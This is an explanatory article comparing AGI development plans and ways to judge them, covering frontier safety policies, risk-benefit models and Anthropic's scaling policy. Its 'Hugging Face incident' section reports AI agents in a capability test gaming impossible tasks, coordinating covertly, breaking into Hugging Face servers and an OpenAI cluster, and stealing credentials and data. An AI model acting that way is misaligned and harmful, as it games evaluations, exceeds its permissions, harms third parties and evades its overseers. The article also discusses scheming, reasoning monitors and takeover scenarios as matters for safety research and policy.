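# Is Any AGI Development Plan Justified? How Developers' Approaches to Safe Development Compare

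## What an AGI development plan is, and why there is no agreed one

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual or economically valuable work. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other companies are trying to build it. An AGI development plan describes who should build the technology, how fast, under what safety conditions, and what should happen if a condition fails. The companies have plans of varying detail, and so do critics who want to slow or stop the work. No plan is generally accepted, and some of the people closest to the work say that a central piece does not exist yet.

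Developers have no agreed plan partly because they define AGI differently. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI defined it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) deals with "Exceptional AGI", meaning a system that would rank among the top 1% of skilled adults, or above them all, in many kinds of work that need no body. This is the fourth of five levels, and the AI testing organization METR notes that the lowest only requires matching unskilled humans. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, talks about a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", which Axios' *Anthropic's warning to the world* (2026) describes as machines with Nobel-level ability in many fields that can work on their own indefinitely.

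For a while, AGI also had a definition in dollars. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology were due to lapse once OpenAI reached AGI, so the two companies needed a definition they could use in a contract. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces the changes in wording. According to a 2024 press report, AGI meant systems able to generate about $100 billion in profits. From October 2025 an independent expert panel was to verify any declaration of AGI, and in April 2026 the clause seems to have disappeared. The physicist Anthony Aguirre, in the essay *Keep the Future Human*, doubts that "human level" can mean much, since people differ enormously in any given skill and intelligence has many dimensions.

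A promise about what a company will do "before AGI" is only as firm as the definition of AGI. In September 2026, after OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's leaders and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, spoke openly of AGI's arrival, as Axios reported in *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. Under other definitions, AGI could still be some way off.

A few more terms come up in every plan. *Superintelligence* is AI far more capable than the best people in nearly every field. *Alignment* means making AI reliably pursue what its developers and users intend, including in situations it was not trained on. *Monitorability* is how well people can tell what a model is trying to do from its actions and its written reasoning. Current models write out intermediate steps, the "chain of thought", before they act, but this helps only while the text stays readable and reflects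 what drives the behavior. *Recursive self-improvement* is AI doing the research that produces more capable AI, which then does the same. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sparks broad AI safety discussion* still called such a system hypothetical in September 2026. Two days before the resignation it covers, OpenAI had announced that it had built an "automated research intern".

### Five questions

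A full plan answers five questions:

1. Who builds AGI: one company, several rivals, a government, an international project, or nobody?
2. How fast should capabilities grow?
3. What safety conditions must hold before the next step?
4. What happens when a condition fails?
5. What end state is the plan aiming for?

Many documents that look like plans answer only one or two of these questions. Forecasts are the easiest to mistake for plans. Of two widely read works from 2025, *AI 2027* expects AI to transform the world radically within a decade, while *AI as Normal Technology* expects gradual change of the kind earlier technologies brought. *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a joint piece in Asterisk by both groups of authors, sets out the two forecasts side by side. Accepting either forecast still leaves open who should build AGI and when they should stop.

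A research agenda lists the technical problems and the methods for attacking them. Google DeepMind's report, a long and careful example, recommends an "observe and mitigate" approach to most risks and precaution for those too severe to learn from by trial and error. The company explicitly excludes governance questions that need wider public engagement, so the report covers safety conditions at length but has little on who should build AGI or what its development should lead to.

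Frontier safety policies, in which a company links dangerous capabilities to required safeguards, come closest to a plan. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework committed the company to pausing a model's development if the model reached a "Critical" level of danger, until better safeguards were ready. That commitment specified what happens when a condition fails, but it binds only one company, which can rewrite it. Anthropic had agreed to pause if its models turned out to have certain capabilities, but it softened that language in February 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026).

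### A request for a plan, and an admission

In January 2025 Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the AI testing group Apollo Research, publicly called for a better plan in *What's the short timeline plan?* (Hobbhahn, 2025). He argued that an AI able to replace a top researcher at a leading lab by 2027 was plausible, and that at this point "acting without a clear plan is irresponsible". He asked readers what plan they would give a lab that says it will build AGI by 2027 and will carry out any plan that delays it by no more than three months.

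Hobbhahn's own answer was deliberately minimal, and he compared it to putting brakes on a car before thinking about airbags or seatbelts. He argued that the default outcome would be catastrophic unless two conditions were met. First, the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system, which a thief could copy and run) must be secure by the time the AI can replace a top researcher. Second, the first AI that greatly speeds up alignment research must not be scheming (secretly working toward its own goals), or at least must not be able to get away with it. To make the second condition checkable, developers should keep their models' reasoning legible, even if this doubled the cost of ordinary uses, and monitor it closely. If the reasoning stopped being legible, they should fall back on controls that assume the model is hostile.

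The post also asked AGI companies to publish detailed plans so that governments, academics and the public could criticize them. Hobbhahn thought the existing safety policies were a step in the right direction but not detailed enough.

Readers who commented on *What's the short timeline plan?* found gaps that match the five questions. One pointed out that the plan assumes governments will not react in time, so it leaves out any work that might get them to react. Another asked what anyone would do with an aligned superintelligence. A third noted that the plan stops at the first aligned AGI and does not cover what happens when somebody else steals or reproduces it. These objections are fair, but Hobbhahn kept the plan narrow on purpose because he assumed nobody would be willing to stop racing.

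The gap remained twenty months later, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on September 8, 2026, accusing it and OpenAI of racing toward self-improving superintelligence. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied in support and put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10%. Hubinger credited Anthropic with a sincere effort but wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" and that the company was not clearly on track to have one. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes the statement at length.

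The 10% figure is a personal judgment that nobody can check. Critics also suspect that AI companies exaggerate the danger to raise their valuations and to invite regulation that favors incumbents. That suspicion fits the talk of extinction better than it fits the admission, since a company that markets itself on safety gains little when its head of alignment science says the central problem has no solution in sight. The admission is also narrower than some of the headlines suggested. Anthropic does have a strategy, in the sense of views about who should build AGI and under what rules. Hubinger said it lacks a method that would make it possible to meet the safety conditions for systems much smarter than people. Two days earlier, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had similarly written that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed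 for much longer.

Even a technical solution would not settle the other questions. In *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*, a paper from the research institute RAND, Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026) describe the debate as polarized and look for things both sides could accept. They propose two prerequisites: a world in which humans living alongside AI keep meaningful agency, and a global security arrangement stable enough to let people build that world. Both are hard to object to, but they describe what a plan should achieve and leave open most of how to achieve it.

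### How the argument got here

OpenAI's charter already contained much of the present dispute. OpenAI worried that late-stage AGI development would become a race with no time for safety precautions, and pledged to stop competing with and start assisting any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to AGI first. A typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". The charter leaves the details to case-by-case agreements and does not specify who judges whether a rival is value-aligned. It also says that OpenAI must be at the cutting edge of AI capabilities, because advocacy alone would not be enough.

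The arguments became public in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, published an open letter asking all AI labs to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. Thousands of people signed it, but the labs did not pause. In May, OpenAI's Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever suggested an alternative in *Governance of superintelligence* (2023). Governments could merge the leading efforts into one project, or everyone could agree to limit how fast frontier capabilities grow each year. An international body like the International Atomic Energy Agency would inspect and audit any effort above a certain threshold, perhaps by tracking computing power and energy use. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever conceded that making a superintelligence safe was an open research question. But they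 argued against stopping, because the benefits would be huge, the cost of building it falls every year, and preventing it would take something like a global surveillance regime, which might fail anyway.

No inspectorate of that kind exists, but the first frontier safety policies came out in 2023, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy in September and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework in December. They tie the pace of development to thresholds that each company sets and applies for itself, instead of to a rule for everyone.

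### The Hugging Face incident

In the summer of 2026 one of these companies, OpenAI, lost control of its own models during a safety test. The main accounts are OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its longer technical report, and an independent investigation by two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control untrustworthy AI.

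OpenAI tested how well its models could break into software by giving tens of thousands of AI agents (models that can use tools and take many steps on their own) tasks from a benchmark called ExploitGym. Each agent had to attack a practice program through one specified weakness and retrieve a hidden string, the "flag", as proof. The agents were supposed to be cut off from the internet and from one another. Most of the agents later involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained for persistence and never meant to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model. OpenAI had switched off some of the usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability.

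Many of the tasks were impossible. Of the 898 tasks, there were 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents went on to discuss with each other. Agents looked for ways to cheat instead of giving up. They found that they could leave messages in a shared internal software service, and they used it as an improvised message board. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) counts roughly 1,200 agents and more than 70,000 messages and files over about five days. The agents divided up the work, and some sacrificed their own tasks to gather information for the group. They also reached the open internet, where about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for much of the field.

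The agents could already produce the flags by cheating, but their written reasoning shows that they expected an automated grader to read their records and reject flags obtained the wrong way. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the grader worked. The grader did not make that check, so the break-in gained them nothing. Many agents noted that what they were doing was out of bounds and did it anyway. A few refused, including one that called the activity "clearly unethical" and wrote, "We won't."

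OpenAI states in its technical report that agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. The agents also copied private evaluation data belonging to Hugging Face's users, and later gained administrator control of one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI found no effect on its customers' data or its products.

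OpenAI did not know this was happening, although one of its teams had noticed message-board activity in late May. In late June a security alert led staff to the same behavior, but they advised that the test did not need to stop. After an outage in early July, the company repaired the service and resumed testing within days, and the attack followed. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on July 16, but OpenAI did not connect it to its own agents until July 20. The company had good tools for reading its models' reasoning but was not running them on these tests. It now estimates that they would have raised an alarm more than a day before the breach. That is plausible, although OpenAI made the estimate once it knew what to look for.

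The outside investigation also has limits. The three researchers spent six days at OpenAI, which set the scope and could redact non-public information. The scope excluded how the behavior arose in training and whether the company's remedies would work. There was too much material for the researchers to read, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack, for most of the analysis. They say they cannot rule out that it misled them.

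OpenAI locked away the research model and shut down the test. On August 18 it announced broader changes in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It had paused one stage of training on its newest models for two weeks, and its largest planned run remained on hold. It made monitoring compulsory for all tool-using training and tests of models at the level of GPT-5.6 Sol or above. This monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity it covers. If staff cannot show within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI also began training its agents to stop or ask for help when they cannot complete a task.

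Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) called this the company's first pause in any development over safety. OpenAI paused partly because of the incident and partly because it had separately judged that Astra, which played no part in the attack, might have reached the "Critical" level for cyberattacks. It released Astra in early September.

OpenAI had attached its strongest safeguards to the models it offers customers, but the failure came from an unreleased model inside the company, during an exercise meant to measure danger. That is awkward for anyone writing a development plan, and OpenAI itself concluded that it needed an approach that "extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework".

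People who agree about the facts of that summer still disagree about what should follow. Anthropic argues that a safety-minded company should build at the frontier and pull its rivals toward safer practice. OpenAI proposes to build in steps, with thresholds that trigger stronger safeguards. Google DeepMind relies mostly on technical methods. All three now speak of "pacing", which means slowing capability gains so that safety work can keep up, but Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) observed that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is stopping. Another group of critics wants developers to stop, at least until someone can show that superintelligence would be safe. US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent takes the opposite view, saying, "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause."

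## How competing plans can be judged

People who call a development plan justified can mean different things. Some mean that it has the best expected outcome, with every possible result weighted by its probability. Others mean that the people who bear the risk accept it. Developers often make the weaker claim that the plan is the best available given what everyone else will do.

In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (Häggström, 2025), the mathematician Olle Häggström uses a taxi ride to distinguish a good bet from an acceptable one. The driver offers to jump an opening drawbridge, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. Sane passengers would refuse, but the driver has at least asked for their consent. Häggström argues that Sam Altman faced a similar choice over releasing GPT-5, but with much larger benefits, a risk nobody could reliably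 estimate, and eight billion people exposed to it, almost none of whom had been asked.

Consent is hard to apply on this scale. If every person had a veto, no large project could go ahead, but without a veto some people bear a risk they never agreed to. Häggström therefore gives up on individual consent, as used in medicine, and asks for democratic consent instead. By this he means elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it.

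The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has suggested that each person name the highest chance of extinction they would accept to let AI development continue. He calls this number the "Faust parameter" and puts his own at 2%, because other dangers also threaten humanity and AI might avert them. Häggström warns against applying such a limit to one product at a time. If every new model carried a 2% risk, humanity would have less than an even chance of surviving 35 releases, so a limit only makes sense if it covers a plan's whole course.

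A justification based on what other developers will do is the easiest to abuse. The AI Futures Project, the nonprofit that wrote the forecast *AI 2027*, guesses in *AI 2040* (2026) that the heads of the leading companies understand the dangers but continue because they see themselves as the lesser evil. That reason can be valid, but every developer can give it, and if they all act on it, they may end up in a race that none of them wanted.

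### Nine criteria

Plans also fail in more specific ways. *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, 2020) contains an early list of things to look for, based on how superintelligence differs from other policy problems. Nine criteria cover most of the current dispute.

*Total risk* is the chance of disaster from anybody's AI, including a rival's. A company that quits on principle reduces its own contribution to zero, but its plan fails on this criterion if a more careless company takes its place.

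A plan's *robustness* is how well it holds up if alignment proves hard. *We need breadth first AI safety plans*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticizes the robustness of Google's April 2025 plan, although it calls the plan the best of any frontier company. The post lists eight conditions and argues that the plan fails if any one of them is not met. If the conditions were independent and each had a 90% chance of holding, all eight would hold only 43% of the time. Having alternatives improves a plan's odds. For instance, Google's plan can survive a failure to align the AI that assists with later alignment work if misalignment turns out to be easy to spot.

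A good plan also *says what developers will do if a safety test fails*. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, the GPT-4 Technical Report concluded that the model was "probably not yet capable" of replicating and gathering resources by itself, and added that the risks needed more research. OpenAI had published no rule for handling an inconclusive result, and it released the model anyway. Under a better proposal on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog, developers who found signs of misalignment in an audit would look for the cause, rewind the training as far as necessary and try again. If they kept failing in the same way, they would change plans and explain why alignment looks intractable.

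*Workability under competition* rules out plans that need more time than the developer has. The philosopher Nick Bostrom writes in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) that it is unclear which developer is ahead, and that any lead is a few months. A plan for one company to pause for five years, while its rivals continue, fails for that reason.

An international halt without inspections fails on *verifiability*. Some countries might continue their work in secret, and others might go to war over false accusations of cheating. Promises about a company's internal conduct are also hard to check, as the Hugging Face incident showed.

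*Reversibility* counts against publishing the weights of a dangerous model, because nobody can recall the copies. It can also count against a ban. Bostrom worries that a short moratorium could become permanent if people find a reason to wait a little longer each time the launch date arrives.

Permanent bans do worst on *benefits lost by delay*. About 170,000 people die every day, mostly of disease and aging, and advanced AI might eventually prevent many of those deaths.

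A plan can succeed technically and still fail on *distribution of power*. *AI 2040* argues that if one company aligned its AI and won the race, a tiny group or even one person would control the world's only army of superintelligences for some months. *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) lists both loss of control to AI and takeover by a few people, and suggests that extreme inequality could lead to such a takeover without a coup.

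Finally, a plan needs a *stable end state*. A two-year pause with no agreed condition for ending it does not have one. Chips and algorithms might keep improving during the pause, so capability would jump suddenly when developers resumed.

These criteria often conflict. Strict inspection makes a slowdown easier to verify, but it also creates a control apparatus that somebody could misuse.

### A calculation with invented numbers

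Suppose that a careful developer and a less careful rival are both building AGI, and that whoever gets there first determines the outcome. Let q be the chance that the careful developer arrives first. Let r(own) and r(rival) be the chance of disaster if the careful developer or the rival wins. Then:

Disaster risk = q × r(own) + (1 − q) × r(rival)

All the figures below are invented.

| Case | q | r(own) | r(rival) | Disaster risk |
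|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody slows down | 0.8 | 20% | 30% | 22% |
| Careful developer slows, probably still wins | 0.6 | 10% | 30% | 18% |
| Careful developer slows, break-even | 0.4 | 10% | 30% | 22% |
| Careful developer slows, probably loses | 0.3 | 10% | 30% | 24% |
| Everyone slows down | 0.8 | 10% | 15% | 11% |

Slowing down halves the careful developer's own risk in every case, but it makes the world safer only if that developer keeps enough of its lead. If q, the chance that the careful developer finishes first, drops from 0.8 to 0.6, total risk falls from 22% to 18%. If q drops to 0.3, total risk rises to 24%, because the more dangerous rival now usually wins. At q = 0.4, total risk stays at 22%. A joint slowdown reduces total risk far more than any of these, since it makes both developers safer without changing which one is likely to finish first.

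The answer also depends heavily on how dangerous the developer believes the rival to be. If r(rival) is raised to 60%, the disaster risk is 28% when nobody slows down. Slowing to q = 0.6 now increases the risk to 30%, although the same step reduced it when r(rival) was lower. If the rival is no more dangerous than the careful developer, with both at 20%, slowing down helps however much of its lead the developer loses. A company that doesn't want to slow down therefore has a reason to judge its competitors dangerous, and outsiders should treat its estimate of r(rival) with suspicion.

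The formula holds the rival's behavior fixed, whereas in formal race models every developer chooses how much safety to give up. The formula also leaves out the benefits people miss while they wait.

### Jones: how much risk is growth worth?

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), Stanford economist Charles Jones asks how much extinction risk those benefits could justify. He starts with an AI that raises economic growth to 10% a year, compared with the 2% the United States has averaged for 150 years. Society chooses how long to use the AI, and each year of use carries a fixed chance of ending humanity, 1% in the main case.

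Another year of AI development is justified as long as the extra growth is worth more than the risk to people's lives. Jones values a year of an average American's life at about $250,000, or six times what that person consumes in a year. As people get richer, they have more to lose and extra consumption matters less to them. With 10% growth and 1% risk, they should stop development once a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption.

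How soon that happens depends on how quickly extra consumption adds less to well-being, which economists measure with the parameter γ (gamma). If γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being. Society runs the AI for 40 years, becomes 55 times richer and accepts a one-in-three chance of extinction. If γ is 2, well-being has a ceiling. Society stops after four and a half years, 57% richer, having accepted a 4% risk of extinction. If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, society should not start at all, even with γ at 1. Jones says both yearly risk figures are "completely made up". The useful finding is how sharply the decision to run the AI, and for how long, changes with them.

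In his second model the risk comes all at once, and Jones calculates the highest risk worth taking:

| γ | 10% growth | Instant infinite consumption | 10% growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

With γ at 2 or 3, even infinite wealth justifies only a small risk of extinction, but longer lives justify a much larger one. Halving the death rate raises life expectancy in the model from 100 years to 200, and extra years do not lose their value the way extra consumption does. The case for accepting a large risk therefore depends much more on medical advances than on greater wealth.

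In Jones's model, people who care more about future generations accept less risk if AI brings only wealth. With γ at 2 and infinite consumption, putting more weight on the future cuts the tolerable risk from 7.1% to 3.1%. But if AI also halves the death rate, the tolerable risk rises above 90%, because everyone born later lives longer too. The figure is this high partly because the model holds the birth rate constant, so fewer deaths make the population grow faster permanently. In a simpler example with a fixed number of births, doubling lifespans still justifies a risk of up to 50%.

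Jones also equates a 10% chance of human extinction with the certain death of 10% of the population. The two are the same for a selfish individual, but Jones acknowledges that many people consider extinction worse, and counting it as worse would lower the tolerable risk. He leaves out safety spending and the option of waiting until the risk falls. Houlden (2024), in *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'*, added pauses to the model. In August 2025, a correction to the code behind those results showed that pausing is sometimes the best choice.

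### Bostrom: when to launch

Bostrom's paper focuses on whether to wait before building AGI. His argument that even a high risk of catastrophe is often worth accepting surprised readers who knew him for his warnings about superintelligence. He compares the decision to a patient's choice of whether to have dangerous surgery for an otherwise fatal disease, and rejects the comparison to Russian roulette.

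Bostrom's paper counts only the interests of people now alive. Bostrom assumes that they have 40 years left on average, and that superintelligence would keep everyone's risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, giving a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. On those figures, launching at once increases the average person's expected remaining lifespan as long as the chance of extinction is below 97%. If AI added only 20 years, the chance would have to be below 33%. Bostrom uses this calculation as a starting point and does not recommend accepting a 97% risk of extinction.

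Next he lets the risk shrink as safety research progresses. Waiting saves lives by making the launch safer and costs lives because people keep dying, at 2.5% a year in the model. The tables in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* give the best delay for different starting risks and rates of progress. Some of the results are:

| Yearly fall in AI risk | Starting risk 5% | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% | Starting risk 80% |
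|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |
| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

The longest delays come when safety research progresses at a moderate pace, because there is no reason to wait if it achieves nothing, and very fast research soon ends the wait.

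In the same model, the best time to launch is when the risk that AI kills everyone has fallen to (m₀ − m₁) ÷ (m₀ + r), where m₀ is the yearly death rate before AGI (1/40), m₁ is the rate afterwards (1/1,400), and r is the continuous rate at which safety work reduces the risk. If safety work cuts the risk by 10% a year, this threshold is about 19%. If it cuts the risk by 50% a year, the threshold is about 3%.

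Other assumptions make the answer more cautious. If people value each future year 3% less than the one before, the eight-month delay in the table becomes 2.6 years. With a starting risk of 50% and no safety progress, the best choice changes from launching now to never launching. But Bostrom finds that giving extra weight to the worst off shortens the delay, because people who are old, sick or poor have less to lose and less time to wait.

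A more realistic version has two stages, building AGI and then fully deploying it. Bostrom expects safety work to speed up sharply once AGI exists, because researchers can test the real system and use it to help them. If he is right, the best strategy is often to move quickly until AGI is available, then pause for months or a few years before deploying it fully, or "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Developers must also be able to keep a dangerous system safely inside the company during the pause, which OpenAI failed to do with the much weaker agents that broke into Hugging Face.

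Bostrom also replaces the fixed launch date with a policy of launching when tests look good and waiting when they do not. In his simulation, the tests can identify a terrible system but cannot reliably distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one. The tests help only if the people in charge let the results change their decision.

Bostrom finds a pause relatively attractive when the leading developer uses its own lead to work on safety, because that pause ends automatically when a competitor catches up. Government moratoriums and international bans can last longer, but they could also push development into military programs or less scrupulous countries. Bostrom does not derive a policy recommendation from any of this.

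### Should only people now alive count?

The most obvious objection is that extinction would also prevent every future generation from existing. Bostrom himself showed in 2003 that if those generations count, even very long delays can be worthwhile when they make extinction less likely. While developers wait, about 2.5% of people now alive die each year, but for humanity's long-term future, the main drawback of waiting is the chance that something else wipes everyone out first. If that chance is 0.1% a year, an invented figure, and AI risk falls by a tenth each year, the same reasoning favors launching when AI risk reaches about 1%. Starting from 20%, that takes 29 years, compared with eight months when only people now alive count.

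Someone who takes future generations into account can still accept some risk. In *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, Binder (2021) was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity as a whole. Binder also found that selfish actors should accept more risk than that, so giving them better safety techniques may not always reduce the danger.

In *Full speed ahead!*, a reply to Bostrom, Häggström thinks most people would be appalled by the offer of a very long life in exchange for even a 1% chance of an AI apocalypse. He thinks they also care about people not yet born. Bostrom considers people's concern for others, but only for others now alive, and he argues that grandparents' wish to protect their grandchildren roughly cancels out young people's wish to save their grandparents. Häggström's strongest objection is that Bostrom doesn't discuss consent.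 Häggström asks for the agreement of at least a solid majority of the world's population.

In the discussion under *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom replied that he does not claim that counting only existing people is correct, but that this approach may be part of a more complicated view and is worth examining by itself. Defenders can add that governments rarely give much weight to people who might live thousands of years from now. These are fair reasons to do the calculation, but they do not address the point about consent. Unlike risky surgery, which a patient can choose, a superintelligence launch would impose its risks on everyone, including those who refused.

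### Plans for different amounts of political will

A plan can do well on every criterion and still be infeasible. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three outside investigators of the Hugging Face incident, started from this point in October 2025 when he set out four plans for dealing with misaligned AI. The right one depends on how much political will there is and how much lead time it can provide.

- Plan A needs the most will. Countries reach a strong international agreement that largely ends the race and allows a long slowdown.
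- In Plan B, the US government makes it a priority to lengthen the lead of American companies, which gives them time for safety work.
- Plan C does without much government help. The leading company spends its own lead on safety.
- Plan D is for a company that will not slow down much. A small group of concerned employees does what it can with limited resources.

This explains some apparent disagreements. Two people can hold the same view of the dangers and recommend different plans because only one of them expects governments to act. Someone can work on Plan D without thinking that racing is wise. Hobbhahn's request for a plan that delays a company by no more than three months belongs near the bottom of this scale.

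Greenblatt also co-wrote *AI 2040*, which reuses the letters for somewhat different plans. Zvi Mowshowitz summarizes them in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*. Plan A is a deal between the US and China to slow down, Plan B uses sabotage to hold back China and other competitors, Plan C uses up the lead over competitors, and Plan D races to superintelligence. A new Plan S shuts everything down. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favors an international halt, has its own four governance scenarios.

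The AI Futures Project recommends Plan A, under which all AI research becomes public and superintelligence arrives in 2040. According to Luisa Rodriguez and Elizabeth Cox, the project gives this plan or something like it a 5–20% chance of happening. Even if it does happen, co-author Daniel Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15%. That is several times Aaronson's limit of 2%, so anyone who shares that limit would have to reject Plan A. The project defends the plan by arguing that every alternative is worse.

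They reject Plan S because they expect a complete shutdown to be hard to win support for and unstable over time. Nate Soares, who supports a shutdown, thinks Plan A is not robust enough because he expects people working with AIs on alignment to settle on wrong answers and push ahead. But he thinks it might produce evidence that persuades leaders to switch to Plan S. Hobbhahn first thought Plan A needed too many unlikely things to go right. He then decided that this reflected how hard the problem is, and called Plan A the best plan so far.

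*AI 2040* also proposes testing plans with "scenario scrutiny", in which a policy's supporters write out, step by step, a plausible story in which it succeeds, and see where they get stuck. Larsen (2026), in *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work*, writes that nobody has publicly done this for a rival plan in nearly as much depth, which makes the plans hard to compare. Larsen helped write Plan A, but the complaint is reasonable. A weakness of the method is that a story has to follow one path. Richard Ngo, who gave feedback on drafts of Plan A, finds it hard to tell which of its events are recommendations and which are there for realism.

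RAND's attempt at common ground is more general. Predd and colleagues describe their two prerequisites, human agency and global stability, as interdependent, and the lettered plans can fail on either. Plan B might give American companies time for safety work, but sabotage could destroy the stability on which the rest depends. A deal between governments could keep the peace but fail on human agency if it left a few executives or their AI systems making the important decisions.

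## Anthropic: build at the frontier and pull rivals towards safer practice

Anthropic builds some of the world's most capable AI models while warning that such models could cause a catastrophe. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, defends this mainly by pointing to the company's influence on everyone else who builds AI. He set out the reasoning in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), an essay published on November 30. It runs roughly as follows:

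1. Many companies and countries can build powerful AI, so somebody will build it whether or not Anthropic takes part.
2. How dangerous it turns out to be depends on how people build and govern it.
3. A careful company at the frontier can develop safety methods, inform the public about the risks and get its rivals to copy good practice.
4. The world therefore faces less risk with such a company than without it.

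Amodei thinks the odds of an AI disaster depend on developers' choices, and he rejects the comparison to rolling dice with fixed odds. Whether a criminal can use a model to make a biological weapon depends on the developer's safeguards and how well it tested them. The risk of people losing control of a model depends on how carefully the developer trained it and whether anyone is willing to hold it back when something looks wrong. He thinks the right choices can make the risks "very small".

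The conclusion depends heavily on the first step. In an earlier essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei wrote that not building AI would either deprive humanity of its benefits or leave the technology to authoritarian powers. A third possibility is that governments stop everyone, which he considers both infeasible and undesirable. Someone who thinks a general halt is achievable can accept the second and third steps and still reject the conclusion.

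### The race to the top

Amodei calls the third step a "race to the top". He means showing that a company can be careful and still succeed, so that competitors copy its practices to attract staff, customers and good press. The term does not refer to building safe AI before somebody else builds unsafe AI.

Amodei's main example is hiring. Many of Anthropic's recruits joined because of a responsible practice the company was known for, and Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He writes that once a few people have done so, the other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

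This is believable, but he calls the practice "X" and names no company that adopted it. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz likes the mechanism, but he points out in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that people who want a job at Anthropic have a reason to praise whatever Anthropic is known for, so rivals may overestimate how much it matters to recruits. Frontier safety policies could be a real case of copying, since OpenAI's came out soon after Anthropic's, although OpenAI may have had its own reasons.

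Amodei admits to "a real tension" in the strategy. A company can do more to improve its rivals' safety practices if it leads, but leading also speeds up the whole field. In the previous section's calculation, the race to the top should lower r(rival), the chance of disaster if a rival gets there first. But a faster race gives every developer less time for safety work, which raises both r(rival) and Anthropic's own risk. Nobody has measured either effect. Amodei says the company's record supports the strategy, and that Anthropic has often given up revenue or a substantial part of its lead for the sake of its mission. He also says, in a parenthesis, that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely, but he gives no test for deciding this.

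### What the Responsible Scaling Policy requires

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary policy on catastrophic risks, contains the company's rules for its own conduct. Version 3.4, which took effect on July 8, has four capability thresholds. For each one, Anthropic separates what it plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks every frontier developer should do.

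| Threshold | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation for all developers |
|---|---|---|
| AI can significantly help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons | Keep or improve current protections, including filters that block dangerous requests and controls against theft of the model | Make a strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
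| AI can replace the rare experts needed to develop new weapons of this kind | Extend those protections to more uses and warn policymakers about the likeliest threats | Make the same argument for well-funded, well-staffed attackers |
| People rely heavily on AI that could plausibly commit sabotage and make a later catastrophe more likely | Report on the models' abilities and behavior, the monitoring and the overall risk | Make a strong argument that the AI will not carry out such sabotage |
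| AI automates or dramatically accelerates AI research | Log and analyze all critical development work, attempt ambitious security research, test alignment systematically and publish the findings | Make a strong argument that even malicious insiders, including the chief executive, could not use the AI to cause a catastrophe, and that the AI is unlikely to cause one by itself |

The difference between the last two columns matters most in the bottom row. Anthropic expects to meet its own industry-wide standard for simple weapons and sabotage, but for automated research it expects only to "lead the industry", and says it cannot by itself guarantee the safety of AI this advanced. The policy no longer contains the old commitment to pause.

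Anthropic counts the research threshold as met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if it observes or expects a doubling in the rate of AI progress that is plausibly due in large part to automation. Doubling the rate means making two years' progress in one. If better algorithms and more computing power normally make models nine times more powerful each year, by Anthropic's measure of effective scale, doubling the rate would make them 81 times (9 × 9) more powerful each year.

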